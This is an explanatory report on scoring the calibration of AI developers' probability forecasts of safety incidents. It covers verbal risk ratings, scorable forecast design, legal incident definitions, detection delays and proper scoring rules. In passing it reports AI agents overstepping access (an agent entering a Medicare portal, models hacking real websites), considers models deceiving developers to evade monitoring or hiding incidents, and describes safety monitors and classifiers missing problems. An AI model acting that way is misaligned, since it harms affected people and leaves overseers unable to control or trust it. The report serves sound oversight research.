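# Evaluating the calibration of AI developers' probability forecasts of safety events

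## What it means for a safety forecast to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Meteorologists check rain forecasts for it, and medical statisticians check the risk scores that doctors use. The same check applies to companies that build large AI models, some of which now make numerical forecasts of what their systems will do after release. Some of these forecasts concern discrete safety events, which either happen or do not happen within a stated period, such as a security incident serious enough that the company must report it, or a model reaching a danger threshold that the company named beforehand.

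A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 1, because only those forecasts rule out an outcome. Suppose a developer says in January that there is a 5% chance that one of its models will cause a reportable incident by the end of the year. If none occurs, the developer can correctly say that it expected this. If one does occur, the developer can correctly say that events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The incident would be some reason to trust the developer less, since a rival who had said 20% gave it four times the probability, but it would not refute the 5% forecast.

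Calibration is therefore judged over a set of forecasts. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) gives the textbook case, in which 100 independent forecasts of 80% are perfectly calibrated when 80 of the events happen. The paper adds that the count will vary by chance, so statisticians test whether the gap between the expected and observed numbers is too large for chance to explain. Even if 100 independent forecasts of 5% are all exactly right, the count will equal the expected five only 18% of the time, and it will fall in the range from two to eight about 90% of the time.

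In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) informally define a forecaster as calibrated if, on the occasions when the forecaster gives a probability of roughly *p*, the event happens roughly a share *p* of the time, for every *p* the forecaster uses often. They credit this definition to Dawid (1982). A forecaster can fail to meet it even when the average forecast is right. Suppose a forecaster makes 200 forecasts, half at 5% and half at 25%, so that 30 events should follow. If 15 events come from each half, the average is exactly right, but the event happened 15% of the time at both levels. In *Calibration*, an article on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call the agreement of averages "mean calibration" and treat it as the weakest of four grades. Agreement at each stated level of risk is a stricter grade. The strictest requires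 the risk to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which models are more likely to cause incidents. For example, if the answer to "will this model cause a reportable incident within a year of release?" turns out to be yes for ten of 100 models, the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happens) is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the event happened in 10% of the cases, but those forecasts don't help distinguish the ten releases that caused incidents from the ninety that didn't.

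The missing skill is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster with only that skill might give a 3% probability to each of the ten releases that go wrong and 0.5% to each of the others. These forecasts rank the releases perfectly, but they are poorly calibrated because the probabilities add up to less than one expected incident, when ten happened.

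| | Stated for the 10 releases with an incident | Stated for the 90 without | Incidents implied | Incidents observed | Releases delayed if the limit is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecaster | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Low forecaster | 3% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 10 | 0 |

The usual measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, would not reveal the low forecaster's fault. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the curve stays the same under any change to the forecasts that keeps their order. Multiplying all the low forecaster's numbers by ten, or dividing them by a thousand, would therefore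 leave the area at 1.

A flat forecaster, who gives the base rate as the probability every time, has an unfair advantage because nobody knows the base rate until the outcomes are in. Dimitriadis and colleagues use this constant forecast as a baseline for forecasting contests, but they compute it after the event. Beforehand, a forecaster has to estimate the base rate from earlier years and from cases that seem similar, and for a new kind of AI system it may be hard to say which cases are similar.

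A forecaster can still be calibrated without a good estimate of the base rate. Gupta and Ramdas review a line of work going back to Foster and Vohra (1998) on forecasters who assume nothing about how the outcomes arise. Such a forecaster tracks past errors and chooses each new forecast partly at random. Over a long enough series, it becomes calibrated to within a small tolerance, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Calibration achieved this way is not sufficient grounds for relying on the forecasts to release a model.

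The last column of the table shows why a safety decision needs both qualities. Suppose the developer delays any release with a forecast risk of a reportable incident of 5% or more. With the flat forecaster's numbers, it delays every release, including ninety that would not have led to an incident. If it uses the low forecaster's numbers instead, it delays nothing and all ten incidents occur. Any rule that calls for action above a set level of risk depends on the absolute size of the forecast probabilities, and a forecaster can rank releases well without getting that size right.

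Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two discriminated almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and those using NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing between the models on discrimination alone would have chosen NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men. Underestimating risk would instead lead to undertreatment, which in AI corresponds to releasing a model with too few safeguards. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, describes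 calibration as the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models most often leave out.

With enough data, the low forecaster is the more valuable of the two. Someone who had watched those hundred releases could learn that "3%" from this source means a serious risk, and could rescale the numbers. The flat forecaster's numbers could not be rescaled into a ranking. Van Calster and colleagues recommend rescaling of this kind for medical models, and note that re-estimating a whole model takes a relatively large sample. A regulator does not have such a sample when a developer has only one or two incidents on record. For now it must either accept the stated probabilities as they are or ignore them, so their calibration matters more, but the small sample also makes it harder to check.

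### Event forecasts, misbehaviour rates and model confidence

Writers on AI use "calibration" to mean at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The forecasts described so far are of discrete safety events. A developer states the probability that something will happen in a given period. Each forecast yields one outcome, usually after a long wait.

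*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can predict a model's misbehaviour rate, which is how often it does something wrong per conversation or per reply. The OpenAI team took conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict the share after release. They use "calibration" to mean how close the predicted rate is to the realised rate, and they say the method turns a safety evaluation into a "checkable forecast".

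A forecast of how often a fault occurs can be checked because the data are plentiful. The sample for one model, GPT-5.4, contained about 700,000 items of real use after release. A fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 70 times in a sample of that size, enough to estimate its true rate to within roughly 25% either way. By contrast, a forecast of whether a reportable incident will occur within a year can be checked against only one yes-or-no outcome when the year ends.

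That makes misbehaviour rates the best source of evidence on whether a developer can foresee what its models will do. But they are a poor substitute for event forecasts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance of seeing it at least once is about one in ten). Converting a rate into the probability of an event also requires further assumptions. If conversations are independent and the failure rate is one in 10 million, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over half a million conversations and 63% over 10 million, so the probability depends heavily on how much people use the product. Some reportable incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), have no rate per conversation.

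Model confidence is the probability a language model gives that its own answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer and the chance that it was right. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model and Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because both models have a Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.103 to three decimal places, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. It is more telling that five of the 15 models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and saying 25% each time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

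None of this is evidence about how well the people who built the models make forecasts. A company could sell an overconfident chatbot and forecast its own security incidents very well, or the reverse. A language model's calibration bears on a company's safety forecasts only if the model writes them, and those forecasts would still need to be scored like anyone else's.

### Why score developers at all

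A developer that wants to release a model will usually argue that it is safe enough. Outsiders know the model far less well than the developer does, so they are badly placed to check this argument, but they can check whether the developer's earlier expectations came true. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan's 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes a check of this kind, which he calls a prediction evaluation. Chan worried that safety tests cover only a small part of the situations in which the public will use a model, so a regulator might learn little from a good result. He therefore suggested testing the developer's understanding as well as the model.

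He considers an imaginary licensing regime. A developer submits a model along with the evaluations it has run. The regulator uses these to build a second set of tests, which cover the same category of task with more varied inputs. It then puts the developer in a monitored setting where nobody can run the new tests on the model, gives it a detailed description of them, and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. Either party then runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer runs them, someone has to make sure that it reports the results honestly.

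Chan argues that a developer who predicts little better than chance does not understand how its test results carry over to new situations, and that its safety claims deserve less belief. The regulator might then ask for more evaluations, attach conditions such as closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer predicts better. A good record would count in the developer's favour. Chan also considers penalising underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily than overestimates.

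Chance accuracy on yes-or-no questions is about 50%, as Chan's example assumes, only if about half the answers are yes or the developer answers by tossing a coin. If a model fails nine tests in ten, a developer who predicts failure every time is right 90% of the time without showing any understanding of the model. Elsewhere in the post, Chan suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. To assess calibration, the regulator would also have to ask for probabilities, because yes-or-no answers cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. This would be a small change to the procedure and would give the regulator more information from each question.

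Chan is far from sure that evaluating developers' predictions is worthwhile. A developer who doubts that its tests generalise could skip the predictions and run more tests. If the model passes those too, perhaps it is safe, even if some of the results were surprising. Predictive accuracy might also vary too little between developers or models to be worth measuring case by case. For example, perhaps nobody predicts these results well, which would only be useful to learn once. Chan also lists practical unknowns, including who should administer the evaluations and whether anyone can predict a model's behaviour without running it. Understanding in one area of use may not transfer to another, so a developer who predicts coding results well may not do so for chemical weapons.

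The suggestion to run more tests has some force against predictions of test results, because those tests can be run. It has much less force against a forecast that a reportable incident will occur this year, because no set of tests can settle that in advance. Someone has to decide about the release before the year ends, based on a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. Too little variation is the more serious concern for event forecasts. Even if developers differ considerably in how well they foresee incidents, a few outcomes a year may be too few to show it.

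## Turning developers' risk statements into forecasts that can be scored

An evaluator can score a developer only on probabilities that the developer stated in advance for events that somebody can later confirm. Developers have published hundreds of pages on the risks of their models, but they have mostly expressed their conclusions in words rather than as probabilities.

### What developers have said so far

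Anthropic has rated some of the same risks several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the risk very low, "but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four risks. The company rated the risk of sabotage by its models, and the risk that someone would use them to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

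In August 2026 Anthropic raised one of these ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems will act against its developer's intentions. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on OpenAI's scale. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

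A probability can't be scored unless it's clear what event it refers to. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*). He gave no date, and people could disagree about which outcomes would count.

None of these statements gives a probability for a defined event by a defined date, so they don't form a series that can be scored. OpenAI made numerical predictions for GPT-5.4, but they were about misbehaviour rates.

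The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts of discrete safety events. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm), and a company can sign a code of practice to help show that it complies. The safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require a signatory to define measurable risk tiers for the main risks, including at least one that its model has not reached. The signatory must then estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

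The signatory may give this estimate as a range of dates or as a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. An evaluator could score a distribution because it gives probabilities for discrete safety events, such as a 30% chance of crossing the next cyber tier by the end of 2027. An evaluator could score a range such as "2027 to 2029" only if the signatory also stated how likely the crossing was to fall inside it.

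The Code is less strict about estimates of harm. Signatories must estimate its probability and severity, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". The EU's AI Office receives the full framework containing the timeline estimates, while the public receives at most a summary. The AI Office could therefore track each company's accuracy, but most outsiders could not. This record would be useful because the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty in risk assessments and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what the margin should account for.

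CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a later taskforce meeting where signatories considered combining several companies' estimates into one for the whole industry. Pooling may well make the estimate more accurate, but an evaluator would also need each company's separate estimate to tell whether that company forecasts well.

### Why nobody can score "very low"

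A single outcome can't refute either a 1% forecast or a rating of "very low", so an evaluator has to check many of them together. A hundred 1% forecasts imply that about one of the events will happen, and the evaluator can compare that with the number that do. This check doesn't work for ratings of "very low" because they don't imply any particular number of events.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the blogger thezvi also complains that he knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". He thinks the conclusion is bound to be a matter of feel. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He read the same arguments and leaned towards "medium". He and Anthropic may disagree about the probability itself or only about which word describes it.

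An evaluator might try to score verbal risk statements by assigning numbers to the words afterwards. Suppose a developer called 100 independent risks "very low" and four of the events happened.

| Evaluator's reading of "very low" | Events expected in 100 | Events observed | Chance of a count at least this far from the expected number, in the same direction | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
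| 1% | 1 | 4 | 2% | The developer underestimated the risk |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 44% | No sign of a fault |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 2% | The developer overestimated the risk |

The verdict depends on the probability the evaluator assigns to the developer's words. An evaluator who chooses that number after seeing the outcomes will find it hard to avoid hindsight bias, even when acting in good faith. Converting words to numbers can also lose distinctions the developer had in mind. A team might privately put one risk at 0.1% and another at 3%, call both "very low", and get no credit for knowing the difference.

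"Cannot rule out" is even less informative. It excludes a probability of zero but is consistent with almost any other probability. OpenAI's statement about Astra would have been just as defensible if the model had turned out to be well below the critical level, so the September announcement isn't evidence that OpenAI forecasts well. The statement may still have been useful as a warning.

Some ratings are not probabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic treats risk in the core of its August argument as the total expected catastrophic harm, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Readers can't recover a probability from a "low" rating in this sense, because it could mean a tiny chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a smaller one.

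The event that a verbal rating refers to can also change. Bowman and colleagues wrote about contributions to later "catastrophic outcomes". In a subsequent risk report, on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered contributions to later "significantly harmful outcomes", a wider category. Comparing the ratings in the two reports would therefore mean comparing the risks of different events.

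Verbal risk ratings still carry some information about which events are more likely. If a developer uses them consistently, events it rates "low" should happen more often than events it rates "very low", and with enough outcomes an evaluator could test this discrimination. To test calibration, the evaluator would need the developer to publish, before the outcomes are known, the probability range each rating stands for, such as 0.1% to 1% for "very low". The evaluator could then score both ends of the range and report only the conclusions that hold at both.

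### The parts of a scorable forecast

A better solution is for the developer to write a forecast that can be scored as written. Along with the probability, it should state the event, the severity threshold, the period covered, the condition under which the forecast applies, the source used to resolve it, the person who decides the outcome, and the date the forecast was lodged.

The event must be observable, which rules out much existing language. Anthropic's February report describes sabotage as action that raises the risk of future catastrophe, and its example of a very large increase is making a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. Even a thorough investigation could not establish whether the probability had risen that much.

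The severity threshold is the mildest version of the event that counts. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* gives an example of a forecaster overlooking it. The company asked an AI forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent gave 15%, largely for reasons that applied to a major attack, such as air defences and the shortage of troops for an invasion. On 24 December the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, which made the answer yes. One miss at 15% is weak evidence of a flaw, but expert human forecasters identified the same tendency in these agents more generally. A safety team asked about "a security incident" could just as easily think of the theft of a whole model and forget about a stolen password.

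One way to prevent this is to ask about several levels at once. MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. It asked them to assume that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices. To score the answers, an evaluator would still need a rule for deciding, in 2030, which level of harm each risk had caused.

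The period needs a first and last day, and the forecast should specify whether the event must begin, end or come to light between them. The condition states what must be true for the forecast to count. A developer might forecast incidents "if the model is released", and then keep the model in-house. Axios reports that Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, which it already uses heavily internally. If the condition fails, the evaluator should cancel the forecast, because recording a "no" would give the developer credit for predicting that there would be no incident when none could have happened.

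The source of resolution is the record that settles the answer. A question such as "will a public database list an incident involving Anthropic?" is too loose, because a company could trigger a "yes" by publishing a warning. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, includes *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry about the company's own risk report. The forecast should name the database, the category of entry and what the entry must show.

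Someone then has to apply these rules to an unclear case. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, depends on Anthropic reporting that a system has reached "CBRN risk level 4", a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Three forecasters had put the date at October 2027. But a developer can revise its thresholds, and thezvi expects any leading company to do so if a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. A forecast should therefore quote the full threshold as it stood on the day the forecast was made, and the person who decides whether it has been reached should not work for the developer.

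The date a forecast was submitted shows what the forecaster could have known. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. A reviewer can reasonably use later evidence, but a forecaster who did so would have an unfair advantage over one who submitted earlier.

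Developers can also change published text. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the report gave it as "very low". An evaluator therefore needs a dated copy that the developer cannot edit. To register a forecast, a developer submits it with the scoring method before the developer can see the outcome.

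The table below illustrates how the statement from Bowman and colleagues could be rewritten as a forecast that can be scored. Anthropic has not made this forecast, and the 2% is invented.

| Part | Original statement | Illustrative rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | 2% |
| Event | Misaligned autonomous actions | An Anthropic model breaks into another organisation's computers without instructions from any person to do so |
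| Severity threshold | Contributes significantly to catastrophe | The break-in injures someone or costs its victims at least $10 million |
| Period | "Later" | The break-in begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Condition | None stated | Anthropic releases at least one new model by 30 June 2027; otherwise the evaluator cancels the forecast |
| Source of resolution | None stated | A regulator's finding, a court judgment or a public statement by Anthropic or a victim, available by 31 December 2028 |
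| Person who decides | None stated | An arbitrator whom Anthropic and the evaluator choose together in advance |
| Date of lodging | October 2025 (publication) | 15 December 2026, with an outside body that keeps a copy |

The rewritten question covers less than the original statement. A $10 million break-in is not a catastrophe, and the original also covered less visible dangers, such as a model that corrupts safety research. A developer could forecast break-ins well and still be badly wrong about those dangers. But the narrower question can at least be scored, and an evaluator could add others, keeping in mind that related incidents provide less information than independent ones.

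### Legal definitions as thresholds

An evaluator could use a severity threshold from an existing law instead of inventing one, because developers would already have to track the events that law covers. The choice of law matters a great deal because different laws' definitions cover different events.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The definition, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), has four categories. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* puts at about 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No injury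 is required, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered theft of a model's weights, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and critical failures of control, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". New York has since revised the Act, so a new forecast would have to quote the revised wording, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

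The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and Samwald and colleagues list the kinds that signatories must report. They include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of a model's weights out of the company. These incidents count even if the model was only indirectly involved.

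On a plain reading, which a court or regulator might not share, four invented events would come out as follows.

| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no injuries follow | No | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring in ordinary use; no harm follows | Yes, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably, with evidence of increased risk | Not by itself |
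| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers without deceiving its developer; no injuries follow | No | Probably, with evidence of increased risk | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | No | Probably not | Yes |

A 5% forecast under SB 53 and a 5% forecast under the EU Code are therefore very different claims, and an evaluator should not compare them. Anthropic's ratings match none of these definitions. The company explains in a footnote to its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions in separate documents.

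More events qualify under the EU list, which helps in building up a record. But incident reports go privately to the AI Office and national authorities, and the Code's commitment to publish summaries covers frameworks and model reports, not incident reports. An outside evaluator would need the developer's consent or a regulator willing to confirm whether a report was filed. A company must also report an incident once it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause, so a forecast that it will file a report can come true even if the suspicion later proves mistaken.

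### Incidents that come to light late or never

Even with a perfect definition, an evaluator can count only the incidents that somebody finds. Suppose a developer makes 200 forecasts of 10%, which is the true probability each time, and 20 events happen. If investigators find only half of the events, the observed rate is 5%, and the developer appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. A rival who forecast 5% each time would appear perfectly calibrated despite underestimating the risk by half.

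Finding half is a plausible assumption. Thezvi describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company. Automated monitors flag suspicious behaviour, an automated filter removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. The monitors check only a sample of some kinds of use, so much of the models' activity never reaches the filter.

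An evaluator who knew what share of incidents were detected could divide the observed rate by that share to get the true rate. If half were detected, an observed rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%. A developer could estimate the share by planting fake incidents and counting how many its staff find. But if they found 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 27% to 73%, and the corrected rate could be between 7% and 18%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 5% itself. Real incidents may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a model is trying to hide them.

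The alternative is to make discovery part of the event. An evaluator can check the forecast "An incident will happen and a regulator will confirm it by a stated date", and in this example the right probability is 5%. The developer is then forecasting its own detection as well as its models' behaviour, and fewer incidents would count if it stopped looking for them. An evaluator who accepts this wording should report how the developer searches for incidents alongside the score.

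Late discovery causes a similar error, but settling forecasts later can fix most of it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. An evaluator who settled a forecast for the second quarter on 31 July would have recorded no incident, whatever source the forecast named. An evaluator who settled it on 31 August would have recorded the incident if the forecast named OpenAI's records as its source, but not if it named the government's.

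Anthropic also learned of some incidents late. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". An evaluator who had already assigned a number to the old rating would have had to start again.

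Legal deadlines don't remove these delays, because a company that takes eight months to notice an incident can still report it on time. Under the EU Code, a company must report within two to 15 days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, depending on the kind of incident. Under SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a developer normally has 15 days, but only one day if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt.

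The resolution date should therefore come well after the period ends. Suppose incidents occur evenly through a year, and half of those still undiscovered are found every three months. On 31 December, people will know of about two-thirds of the year's incidents. After another year, they will know of about 98%. The three-month figure is made up, and an evaluator with real data on delays should use that instead. But an extra year seems a reasonable minimum, because the classifier gap went unnoticed for eleven months.

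An evaluator should score a set of forecasts together, after the resolution date has passed. A "yes" can be settled as soon as somebody confirms the incident, but a "no" has to stay open until that date, so the forecasts that settle early are all ones where the event happened. Suppose a developer makes 20 forecasts of 10% and two incidents come to light by June. If the evaluator scores only those two forecasts, the event happened both times, and 10% looks far too low. If another incident comes to light after the set has been scored, the evaluator can publish a corrected score beside the original to show how much the delay mattered.

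## Scoring forecasts with log loss and the Brier score

After the resolution date, an evaluator can score each forecast by comparing its probability with the outcome. The two usual scoring methods are log loss and the Brier score.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast of *p*, it is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A forecast of 5% scores 3.00 if the event happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same 5% forecast scores 0.95², or 0.9025, if the event happens and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both measures, and a forecaster scores zero only by giving 100% to what happened.

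Brier (1950) proposed the squared score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by stating whatever would earn a good mark instead of what they expected. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) traces log loss to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

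Authors define these scores slightly differently, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing published numbers. Brier added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the score. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the units used here. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the signs so that higher is better. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which makes every log loss 1.44 times as large. When a question has more than two possible answers, authors usually add up the squared errors for all of them. That is why *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast world events, can report a Brier score of 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly over the answers, while an even spread on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25 in the units used here.

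### Twelve invented forecasts

Suppose a developer makes twelve forecasts of discrete safety events, and three of the events happen. The developer had assigned them probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Did the event happen? | Log loss of each | Brier score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | No | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 5% | 2 | No | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 1 | Yes | 2.996 | 0.9025 |
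| 10% | 3 | No | 0.105 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 1 | No | 0.223 | 0.0400 |
| 20% | 1 | Yes | 1.609 | 0.6400 |
| 30% | 1 | No | 0.357 | 0.0900 |
| 60% | 1 | Yes | 0.511 | 0.1600 |
| Total | 12 | 3 events | 6.15 | 1.87 |
| Mean | | | 0.513 | 0.156 |

The three events account for 83% of the log loss and 91% of the Brier score, although they make up only a quarter of the record. The event forecast at 5% alone accounts for 49% of the log loss and nearly as much of the Brier score (48%), even though log loss is the one with a reputation for letting a single surprise dominate.

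The two scores differ much more when the surprising event had a lower forecast. If the developer had put that event at 0.5% instead of 5%, its mean log loss would have risen from 0.513 to 0.705, but its mean Brier score would have risen only from 0.156 to 0.163. The Brier penalty for a single question cannot exceed 1, and the 5% forecast had already received a penalty of about 0.90.

### Why an honest probability scores best

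Scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the outcome, without squaring, would reward developers for understating the risk of rare events. Suppose a developer believes that an incident has a 5% chance of happening. If it forecasts 5%, its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095. If it forecasts 0%, its expected score is 0.05, which is better because a lower score means a smaller error. Under this rule, a developer gets its best expected score by forecasting zero for any event it believes has a chance below 50%.

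A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) prove this for yes-or-no events in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* by differentiating the expected score. For the Brier score, rearranging the terms of the expected score is enough.

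Let *q* be the chance that the event happens and *p* the forecast. The forecaster scores (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster chooses only *p*, which doesn't appear in the last term. The squared term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only the honest forecast has the lowest expected score. Any other forecast raises the expected score by (*p* − *q*)².

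The expected log loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

Its derivative with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until *p* reaches *q* and rises after that, so the minimum is at *p* = *q*. The loss that remains there, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), is the entropy of the event. Subtracting it from the expected log loss leaves the expected excess:

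*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when *p* = *q*.

These proofs hold whether *q* is the forecaster's private belief or the real chance of the event. In the first case, an honest forecast gives the best expected score, and in the second, an accurate one does. The average score over many forecasts is also proper, because the forecaster does best by minimising each term separately.

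But the guarantee covers only the expected score. When 5% is the right forecast, the event doesn't happen 95% of the time, and in those cases a developer who said 0% scores better than one who honestly said 5%. The proofs also assume that forecasters want the best expected score, which may not be true in a contest where only the winner gets a prize.

### Errors about rare events

Suppose the true chance of an incident is 1% and a developer forecasts 0.1%, underestimating the risk tenfold. A forecaster who gave the true probability would have an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected log loss of 0.056. The developer's error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081 and the expected log loss by about 0.014. Because the two scores are on different scales, it is easier to compare the relative changes, which are 0.8% for the Brier score and 25% for log loss.

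| Forecast when the true chance is 1% | Expected excess Brier score | Expected excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000100 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
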